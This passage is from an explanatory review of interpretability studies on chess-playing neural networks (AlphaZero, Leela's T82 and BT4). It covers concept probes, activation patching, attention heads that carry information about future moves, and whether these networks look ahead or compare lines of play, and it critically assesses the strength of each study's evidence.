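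They found a second hint in the probe's mistakes. In 12 of the positions where the probe differed most from Stockfish's total score, it favoured White more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a pending recapture because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to allow for what comes next. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers say they did not select a favourable example, because this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. But a heuristic that treats an attacked queen as nearly lost would produce the same errors.

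The evidence is clearer on how the network computes the moves available in the present position. The researchers used a method that needs no concept labels to split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended them across the board. A pattern in the third layer seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Look-ahead must start with knowing which moves are possible, but any heuristic about attack and defence needs the same information.

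### Why a readable concept may not matter

McGrath and colleagues caution that no r² threshold marks the point at which a concept is present. A low score may only mean that the information is spread over too many activations for a sparse probe to capture, or that the network and Stockfish assign different values to the same threats. A high score may reflect something that merely correlates with the concept in ordinary games.

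The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from a rook. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so the position differs in at least two concepts. Altering the network's activations directly instead might produce a combination that never occurs in play, and the later layers could output nonsense.

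Probes could read Stockfish's imbalance term, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers, but the concept may not matter much to the network. Probes could not read it from the last layer before the policy and value outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's evaluation.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. For each of several standard connecting patterns, they built 100 positions that the agent could win only by using the pattern. By the end of training, it used all of these patterns to win. It was worse at avoiding dead cells, where a piece can't affect the result, and still played useless moves in a quarter of those tests. Such tests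 show that an agent can act on a concept, but not that it does so through the representation the probe found. Lovering and colleagues did not test this causally.

They also found that the agent, using tree search, began to pass the tests before probes could detect the concepts in the network, as one would expect from amortized planning. This also means that the network can learn a concept from the results of a calculation without learning the calculation itself.

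The concepts so far all describe the present position rather than a plan over several moves. Heuristics are built from such concepts, so finding them in AlphaZero fits a heuristic account at least as well as a search account. It doesn't count against search, because a network that searches would still need a way to judge the positions it reaches.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) draws bolder conclusions from probes of the 270-million-parameter DeepMind transformer. The probes tested for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The best probes were 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically dropped to 50% to 65% by layer 15. The paper describes the later representations as "alien". A more ordinary explanation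 is that the network has already used the concepts by then and its later layers compute the move, as McGrath and colleagues suggest for threats. In Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences for most Stockfish concepts hold fairly steady through the middle layers. A later section covers whether concepts can steer Leela's choice of move.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested generality by applying probes trained on standard chess to Fischer random chess. Their abstract reports a 10% to 20% drop in accuracy, but their detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. They attribute the drops to patterns the network memorized. But they used only 40 Fischer random positions per concept, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. A probe can also fail on unfamiliar positions when the network still represents the concept but in a slightly different way.

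### Concepts that explain a plan

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that apply to a sequence of moves and that people may not know. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's tree search to generate contrasting examples.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the continuation that the search preferred and one that it had examined but rated clearly worse. They ran the network on every position along both lines and recorded the activations, z⁺ for the better line and z⁻ for the worse. A concept is then a direction v in the space of activations, found by solving

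minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

The minimization keeps v sparse. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so some margin is needed to rule it out. If the better line works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers compared the better line with several worse ones that branched off at different points, which made v less likely to reflect something peculiar to one comparison.

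Schut and colleagues (2023) checked the method on concepts with known labels, where positions that have the concept should score higher on v than positions that don't. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that this held in the last layer before the policy and value outputs for 99% of comparisons about which pieces were on the board, 92% of those about themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76% of those about Stockfish's terms.

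They also pushed the network's activations in the direction of v while it solved strategy puzzles on the same theme. The network solved more of the puzzles with this change, and the more accurate vectors helped most. This goes beyond probing because it shows that the direction can affect which move the network chooses. The result gives some support to the claim about control, but only for labelled concepts of single positions, not for the new concepts that were supposed to explain plans.

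The search for new concepts produced many vectors, and two filters removed nearly all of them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers found positions that fitted the concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of such positions. They then checked whether the earlier version chose the same moves as the final version in new positions that fitted the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The earlier version learned more when trained on these positions than on random ones, but its play on random positions also improved more, so part of what it learned was probably general chess skill.

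The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving under 2% of the original set. This measures novelty only indirectly, because it depends on which positions occur in the two sets of games, and a strong player might well understand an idea that seldom comes up in human play.

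### Can grandmasters learn the concepts?

Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, first trying to solve four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

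In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken Black's king, and planned to retreat it to the natural square afterwards. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the weakness. Such concepts look more like planning than king safety or material does, because the purpose of the first move becomes clear only several moves later.

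All four players improved, from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's continuations and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small.

The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which appears to be too small. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Because scores change by whole puzzles and the total gain was 11, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but much less certain than reported.

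It's also unclear what the players learned. The researchers compared the players' scores only with their own earlier ones, and they acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and at least one had many other reasonable moves. The study is decent evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in its activations.

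### From a concept to a calculation

These concepts are closer to look-ahead than material or king safety are, because they help distinguish good continuations from bad ones. But the tree search generated those continuations, and the researchers gave the network each future position as a separate input. The network's activations on those positions therefore need not reflect any look-ahead it does from the starting position. Both lines share the starting position, so it cancels out of the comparison.

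A vector that scores higher along the better line could therefore represent a feature of single positions, such as active pieces, or even a rough estimate of who is winning. A network could yield such vectors by evaluating each position well, without ever representing a future move. A more direct test would be to try to read the later moves from the activations at the starting position, as researchers have done with Leela.

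The teaching experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The student did have to choose the first move in a single pass, and it succeeded on positions it had not seen, but it could have done so by recognizing a multi-move pattern.

This work contributes most to the question of whether learned search in general can be detected. The layers of AlphaZero's network described above have about 24 million parameters, only slightly more than the largest maze networks. But chess is far richer than a maze, and simple probes still found concepts that took people centuries to develop, in a network that had no human games to copy. The probes of the DeepMind transformer extend this result to a network more than ten times as large. It is therefore reasonable to expect that researchers can also read some high-level information from language models if they know what to look for.

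The evidence that AlphaZero searches is much weaker. It suggests a possible one-move look-ahead, without testing whether the network uses it. These results also don't count much against deeper look-ahead. Most of the human concepts stopped becoming easier to read by the tenth of the twenty layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later ones. If the network works through future moves before choosing one, it may well do so in those later layers, and probes for king safety or material would not detect it.

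## Does Leela's network represent its own future moves?

Jenner and colleagues looked directly for representations of future moves in Leela's network. They gave it puzzles with a single winning line and found that, in many of them, its choice of move depends on information about the same player's next turn.

### The network and its training

The study used T82, a version of Leela with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. T82 was the strongest network the Leela project officially supported when the study began. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* now lists the larger BT4 first, and the developers enter BT4 in engine competitions.

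T82 represents each square of the board with a vector of 768 numbers. Initially, this vector depends on the piece on the square and on which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network needn't learn to play White and Black separately. Leela also relies more on attention than a typical transformer does. In each layer, the sub-network that processes one square at a time is only a third wider than the vector, instead of the usual four times as wide. T82 also has the whole-board attention bias described earlier, which was originally called smolgen.

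At the end of the pass, the policy network scores a move from a source square s to a target square t as

score(s → t) = A(h_s) · B(h_t)

Here h_s and h_t are the final vectors at the two squares, A and B are small two-layer networks, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The network then rules out illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

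No other square enters this formula. Any information that affects the score of a knight move to g6 must therefore have reached g6 or the knight's current square by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on their source or target squares. This gave them a few squares to examine in each puzzle instead of 64.

Later work on BT4 supports part of this guess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that the information that matters most for a move gathers on its source and target squares over successive layers. But this result concerns the move the network is about to play, where the output formula more or less forces the pattern. It doesn't show whether the same holds for later moves.

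T82 learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played with a tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains what the policy network has to reproduce. If the search visited move m a total of N(m) times, the target probability for that move is

π(m) = N(m) / Σ N(m′)

where the sum runs over all legal moves. A move that took up 90% of the search's visits has a target of 90%.

Jenner and colleagues made one change to T82 before studying it. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, so researchers who alter the current position would also have to invent a matching history. The choice of history usually didn't affect the output, but sometimes it changed the output a lot for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network a little further so that it behaved the same with or without a history. The new version was as strong as the old one, and the attention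 heads they had already interpreted still seemed to serve the same functions, although they checked this only informally.

### Choosing puzzles that a small network fails

They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. To choose them, they used a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which is convolutional and has only 390,000 parameters. In each puzzle they kept:

- The small network gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation.
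- Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- The small network gives at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

The small network's failure suggests that simple heuristics don't solve the puzzle. This condition is quite strict because the small network must fail on every turn the player has, not only the first. In a puzzle that ends in checkmate, it must give the mating move a low probability even when that move can be played immediately. The small network could solve most of the discarded puzzles.

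The researchers needed puzzles that Leela solves correctly. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may still be looking ahead along a mistaken line, but they wouldn't know which of the many mistaken lines to look for. They also needed the opponent to have an obvious reply. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single 3rd move to find.

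According to the paper, Jenner and colleagues set these thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand and didn't tune them on the results of the experiments. That is somewhat reassuring, but they chose to use a weaker network because of early results. In a post about the project, they report that their first experiments, on ordinary puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weaker network could solve.

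The filter uses only the two networks' outputs, not Leela's activations, so it doesn't make the findings spurious. But it does mean the average effects below apply to an unusual set of positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and in the comments on the post they say the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

The puzzles also had to give the opponent an obvious reply, which further limits the conclusion. Calculation in chess is hard largely because the opponent has choices, and these puzzles mostly leave that difficulty out. Although they are well suited to finding look-ahead, they are a poor test for search.

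### Choosing the alteration

The results of activation patching depend on how the altered position differs from the original. When Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a randomly chosen puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, so they learned little about any particular mechanism. The results were much more useful when they altered the position by hand, making a small change that affected the best move in a way that wasn't obvious.

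They then automated this with the small network. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept an alteration only if it reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while lowering the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. This excluded crude changes, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece will land. They also excluded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often create a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. Of the remaining alterations, they used the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

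The paper's main example is the combination from the introduction. White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

The altered position differs at h6, which lies between h4 and the king. When h6 is occupied, the rook's check no longer reaches the king, so the knight sacrifice fails. This change hardly affects the small network, but it makes Leela much less likely to play the knight move. Leela's decision about g6 must therefore depend on whether h6 is empty. The experiments test whether information about h6 reaches that decision through h4, where the rook will land on the third move.

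### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues patched each square's vector after each layer, one at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the example, patching h6 necessarily has the largest effect in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers g6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the network reads the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers the largest effect comes from h4, the rook's future square. This order fits look-ahead well, with information about the obstacle going from h6 to h4 and then to g6, the square of the move Leela must choose now.

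The same order appears in the averages over the whole set of puzzles. After layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88 ± 0.04. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log odds of 0, so the new probability is

e^(−1.88) / (1 + e^(−1.88)) = 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 13%

If Leela had instead started at 90%, the same fall would leave it at 58%, and it would still choose the winning move.

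For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the 1st move's target. These maximums averaged only 0.55 ± 0.01, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the most important of about 61 squares in each puzzle, chosen after measuring their effects. If the 3rd move's target mattered only because it tends to be near the enemy king or on an open line, some other square should often matter as much.

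The margins of error are small because there are thousands of puzzles, but they cover only chance variation. Jenner and colleagues note that unknown systematic errors could be far larger. Perhaps more importantly, the effect averages 1.88 but varies a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that some puzzles show no effect at all, even after filtering. He had looked at some of these and thought he could explain many of them, but conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

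The squares of the 2nd move have much less effect, which is a bit puzzling. In the example, the rook can give mate only because Black's pawn has left the h-file, so a full calculation would have to include Black's capture. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much processing, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the 1st move any worse. They also don't know why the network seems to store the information mainly on target squares rather than source squares.

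### Heads that connect one move to another

If the network uses information about the 3rd move to choose the 1st, attention must carry that information between the two moves' squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching one head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than patching any other.

The attention pattern of a head is a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In L12H12, the weight that brings information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target (from h4 to g6 in the example) was often large. It was the largest weight in the table in 29.8% of puzzles.

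Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

The weights a square gives to all 64 squares add up to 1, so the single weight can make up at most 1/64 of the table's total. The other 4,095 weights include every other route by which the head brings information to g6, so the result can't just reflect how important g6 is for the output. It also matters that the information comes from h4.

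This is probably the most striking result in the paper, since the experiment removes just one of the network's about 1.5 million attention weights. The effect was at least 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, but it was smaller in most. L12H12 is one route by which information about the 3rd move reaches the 1st, and the researchers expect there are others.

The researchers also looked for attention heads that work out what the 3rd move would achieve. Many of Leela's heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of one kind of piece. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting patterns in random positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers. If the 3rd move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass on information about what the rook would attack from there.

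To test this, they blocked all information leaving the 3rd move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes the move. They left open the connection back to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move itself but not what follows from it. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues past the 3rd move, which excludes the knight sacrifice on g6. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

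Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The comparison with other pieces is more informative because it keeps the square the same. It shows that the network depends on what this particular piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

The experiment is less precise than the one on L12H12, because it interferes with more than twenty heads across the network. Jenner and colleagues also say that these heads probably have many simpler functions, such as computing which pieces currently attack each other.

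Leela's design probably makes such heads easier to learn. T82's input already lists which squares a piece can reach from each square, and the attention bias can favour the same pairs of squares. In a newer network of the same family, Monroe and colleagues describe a head that draws information to a white rook's square. The attention bias favours squares a rook's move away, the rest of the attention score favours important pieces, and together they single out a pinned black knight. A language model has no comparable built-in table of which words can follow from which plans.

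Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments on the value network, measuring the log odds of a win rather than of a move. The results were similar, as expected, since the two networks share nearly all their layers. The only new finding was that another head, L14H3, matters a great deal for the value.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

Patching shows that a square holds important information, but not what the information is. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the 3rd move, and modelled it on the way L12H12 computes its attention. Given the target square of the 1st move, t₁, the probe estimates the probability that the 3rd move's target, t₃, is square y:

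Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) )

Here h_y and h_t₁ are Leela's vectors at the two squares after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices, each of which reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 32. The probe multiplies the two shortened vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score for every square y. The softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities. The paper's formula also includes a constant in every score, which cancels out in the softmax. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector separately.

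In the example, the probe receives g6 as t₁ and should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the source square of the 3rd move from its target square, so the two probes together predict the whole move.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% ± 1% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% ± 2% on a copy of Leela with random parameters. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but in the detailed results it appears to be accuracy in predicting the target square alone.

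A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe's 15% accuracy on an untrained network shows that even that network passes on some useful information about the position. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that training made the 3rd move far easier to read, but not how hard the move is to predict. The puzzles all have one clear continuation, and the probe already receives the square where the winning 1st move lands. Training a small network from scratch to predict the 3rd move from the board would help measure that difficulty.

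Jenner told Filan that he would be wary of any claim about mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the probe could be used to change which move Leela prefers. The researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, and this often damaged Leela's play, but so did random changes of a similar kind. They have no result in which adding a vector from the probe makes Leela prefer a different move. Bush and colleagues do have such a result in Sokoban, where adding vectors from their probes made the agent take the longer route. In that respect, the evidence for a plan is better in Sokoban than in chess.

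The probe and the interventions partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The probe is clearly about the 3rd move, but it doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. The interventions show that the network uses something on the 3rd move's square, but calling this a representation of the move takes some interpretation, because recognizing a multi-move pattern could also require information from h4. A later section discusses that objection.

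The results seem reproducible. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the same criteria to the same network and got 23,601 puzzles, on which the probes reached 90%. Its experiments build on the original code, so they might not reveal a mistake in it.

Detecting the 3rd move depended heavily on knowing where to look. In their post, Jenner and colleagues say they first considered probing for entire future positions. But they couldn't easily answer questions such as whether the network would represent the most likely future position or a different one for each possible move. These questions mattered because a linear probe works only if its labels match the network's format. The successful probe predicts one square, in puzzles with one correct answer. The researchers copied its form from an attention head they had already found.

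### Sacrifices, and what remains unexplained

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, as they do when Black takes the knight on g6. This happens in 47% of the original puzzles. The difference probably arises because many of the selected puzzles begin with a sacrifice, which the small network tends to miss.

Jenner and colleagues analysed the two kinds of puzzle separately. In the roughly 3,800 puzzles where the squares differ, nearly all the effects are noticeably weaker. Most still follow the same pattern, but the result for L12H12 is reversed, and removing the single weight does less than removing the other 4,095. They also tested whether the head in these puzzles carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target instead, but that connection mattered even less.

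L12H12 may therefore specialize in sacrifices, or at least do something different in other positions. This is consistent with the claim that Leela looks ahead, which needs only some clear cases, but it is evidence against a single general mechanism for passing information from later moves to earlier ones. If each type of combination has its own mechanism, the look-ahead is closer to a collection of learned patterns than the averages suggest.

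It's also unclear how common look-ahead is in positions where these methods don't find it. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because a network probably can't switch a circuit off completely, but that heuristics often determine the move anyway. That is plausible and would explain why the ablations have no effect in some puzzles, but we can't use the same ablations to distinguish this case from one with no look-ahead.

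The experiments also don't recover an algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues could say what each layer of their tree-climbing network does, but in Leela's network only a few important squares and heads have been identified, and much of the computation around them is unexplained. Jenner described two procedures that would fit the results. Leela might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate on h4, and look for a present move that prepares it. Or it might take each promising present move, work out a good continuation, and use that to evaluate the move. The first would resemble how the tree network works back from its goal, while the second is closer to what a chess program does.

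Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of their paper and "clear evidence" in the published version. The later wording is better, since a proof would presumably require knowing which procedure the network follows.

All the experiments follow only the correct line of play, so they can't show whether Leela compares it with others. Leela could examine one promising line and fall back on some safe move if the line turns out badly, which would be look-ahead without search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the same network considers alternative lines and looks further ahead than the third move.

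## How many moves ahead does the network look, and does it compare lines of play?

A player looks ahead by working through one promising line to find out whether it wins. Search also requires comparing how two lines end in order to choose between them.

Every policy network compares moves in its final step, where a softmax turns their scores into probabilities and gives the highest-scoring move the highest probability. It does this even if all the scores come from heuristics, so the step counts as search only if the scores of several moves each depend on where those moves lead. A full search also makes comparisons further along each line. A chess program judges a move, such as a sacrifice, by the opponent's strongest reply, so it has to compare the replies. The softmax can't do this because it covers only the moves available now.

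### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Jenner and colleagues had found weaker effects in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. To separate such cases, Cruz gave each puzzle a code with one digit per move. The digit identifies the square where the move lands, and squares are numbered in the order they first appear. In the knight sacrifice, White's knight lands on g6 (square 1), Black's pawn captures it there (1 again), and the rook lands on h4 (square 2), so the code is 112. If Black's reply had landed on another square, the code would be 123. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures on square 1, then on square 2, and the player's 5th move lands on a third square.

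Cruz used the same version of T82 and the same set of about 22,000 puzzles, added about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and analysed only codes with at least 50 puzzles. The filter for the seven-move puzzles was looser, because the weak network could give the winning move a probability of up to 20% and the opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious. Heuristics may therefore explain more of Leela's success on the longer puzzles.

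### The 3rd, 5th and 7th moves

The effect of patching a future move's square depended mostly on how that move related to the two before it:

| Last three moves | In chess terms | Examples | Effect of patching the last move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, C | The opponent moves, and the player captures the piece that moved | 122, 11233 | Weak |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | 123, 11234 | Moderate |
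| A, A, C | The opponent captures the player's piece, and the player moves elsewhere | 112, 11223 | Strong |

The same order held for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th move it held only in part, and the effects were small. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of the network's lookahead. The paper describes this as looking "up to seven moves ahead", which slightly overstates the distance, because the 7th move of a line comes six moves after the present one, on the player's fourth turn.

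Probe results were similar. In puzzles with the code 1123456, the probes' accuracy fell with each successive move, and for the 7th it was only slightly higher than on a network with random parameters. Some of this decline may have occurred because fewer long puzzles were available to train the probes.

In the "12345" puzzle set, the probes could decode both players' moves, but they decoded the opponent's move 4 less accurately than the player's own move 5. This would be odd if the network worked through the line in order, since move 5 is usually good only because of move 4. Patching the squares of the opponent's moves also had little effect of its own in any puzzle set where those squares were distinct. The network may represent its own later moves as goals and the opponent's replies only indirectly.

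### Which heads do the work

L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square, mattered most in puzzles of type 112, where patching it lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 0.73. It mattered much less in other puzzles. No single head mattered much in puzzles of type 122 or 123.

L12H12 also did more in lines that end in checkmate. L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more active in lines that don't. L12H17 hardly mattered in 3-move puzzles. In some 5-move puzzles, it carried information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square and did almost nothing else that Cruz could detect. Cruz gives a rule for which codes L12H17 responds to, but it also responds strongly to 11222 and 12223, which don't fit the rule.

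*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the test on different puzzles, in which Leela finds the winning move partway through its layers and then discards it. On these puzzles, L12H17 and a third head, L13H3, behaved much like L12H12. Two other heads that Cruz had singled out, L11H10 and L11H13, had no visible effect.

More surprisingly, L12H12 works across several time steps. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's and also directly to the 1st's. In a few 7-move sets, it carries a little from the 7th to the 1st. It responds to a sacrifice followed by a move elsewhere, whether the sacrifice comes now or two turns later. If a line contains two such sequences, the later one often takes precedence. Despite exceptions such as 12334, the network generally seems to reuse one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each depth, which is some evidence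 of generality, at least within chess tactics.

Although Leela reuses L12H12, the head runs only once per pass, so it can't bring information from the 5th move back to the 3rd and then carry the result to the 1st. By contrast, the tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues repeats its step, climbing one edge per layer. In Leela, L13H3 is one layer after L12H12 and carries information from the 3rd move to the 1st in some 5-move puzzles, so the two heads could form a short chain, but Cruz did not test whether they do.

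### Positions with two good lines

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz selected positions where it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, the network had to give at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single third move. One of the two lines had to be the principal variation. The two first moves could not share a square, and neither could the two third moves. Cruz also excluded principal variations that end in mate, because the network seems to process those differently. These criteria left 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles.

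The altered positions used for patching had to make the first moves of both lines, A and B, worse, so that the alteration itself wouldn't favour either line. Patching the square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and patching the square of A's first move did the same for B's. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the log odds of A's first move too. Damaging the network's representation of the later part of one line therefore often makes it more likely to choose the other.

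This sounds like comparison, but the softmax alone could produce it. Suppose that A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves every other score unchanged, the new probability of A is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45e⁻¹ + 0.10) ≈ 63%

The log odds of A rise by about 0.73, although A's own score has not changed. Measuring the scores before the softmax would show whether information about line B reaches the calculation for A. Cruz measured log odds, which combine changes in A's own score with changes in the other scores.

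The experiment shows that, within a single forward pass, the first move in each of two lines depends on that line's third move. The original experiments followed only the winning line. The altered positions contain a change that spoils both lines, so the patched squares probably carry information about whether a line works. If so, the network looks ahead along two lines and the softmax picks the better one, which is a minimal form of search.

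The evidence for this is thin, though. The published plots cover four sets of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The effects are smaller than in the single-line experiments and vary between sets. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the network also noticeably favoured one of the lines.

When Cruz removed single attention weights in L12H12, the head appeared to carry information along each line of play separately, with no significant flow between lines. Some information did pass between lines in positions with two different mates in two that both begin with a sacrifice. Cruz composed these positions by hand because none of the Lichess puzzles fit. In the first of them, Leela chose neither mate. The flow between lines could mean that the network compares the two mates, or just that L12H12 connects any likely mating square to any likely sacrifice.

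Cruz acknowledges that the study can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network could produce much of the two-line experiment's results if it had memorized two combinations and each raised the score of its own first move.

### Tracing a move through BT4

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* takes a broader approach and asks which parts of the newer BT4 network contribute to each candidate move. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many computations. The researchers therefore trained replacements for the two parts of every layer, attention and the sub-network that works on one square at a time. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on a given square. For the sub-network, the replacement computes

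z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the input at one square, and TopK keeps the 30 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The output ŷ should match the original sub-network's output. The attention version works similarly but also shows which square each feature's information comes from.

Many features have simple meanings, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "the player's bishop can reach this square". The replacements account for more than 60% of the variance in each part's output, so they may miss a fair amount of the computation in some layers.

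To build what the paper calls a reasoning pathway for a move, the researchers:

1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes.
2. Keep the most influential features, 200 of them in the main example.
3. Remove each of these again and record how the later ones change.
4. Draw an arrow from one feature to another wherever the change exceeds 10%.

In the main example, White can mate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't defend the pawn because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gives the mating move only 28.8%, while it gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

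The pathway for the mating move included three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that represent the bishop on d3 controlling h7. Cutting the connection between d3 and h7 in all three lowered the move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%, but that pushes the network into a state it may never reach on its own.

Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This is good evidence that the network takes the defence into account, but the defence is part of the present position.

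White's pawn on g2 has no obvious connection with the mate, but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Before the softmax, the mating move's score rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while the pawn capture's score fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the other queen move's fell from 1.95 to −2.24. The researchers interpret this as the network overrating defensive considerations.

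Checkmate wins the game, so no other move can have a better outcome. A network that reliably compared these three moves by their outcomes would put nearly all the probability on mate. BT4 finds nearly all mates in one, and the researchers chose to study this failure. Still, this single failure shows that the final scores can reflect something other than a comparison of outcomes, even when the outcome is one move away.

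### Separate pathways

The researchers then compared the pathways of BT4's top two moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 7.05%, which means the two moves shared roughly 13 of their 100 features. The overlap was 1.63% in positions where the top move led by at least 80 percentage points, and 8.39% where it led by at most 20. Two random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.

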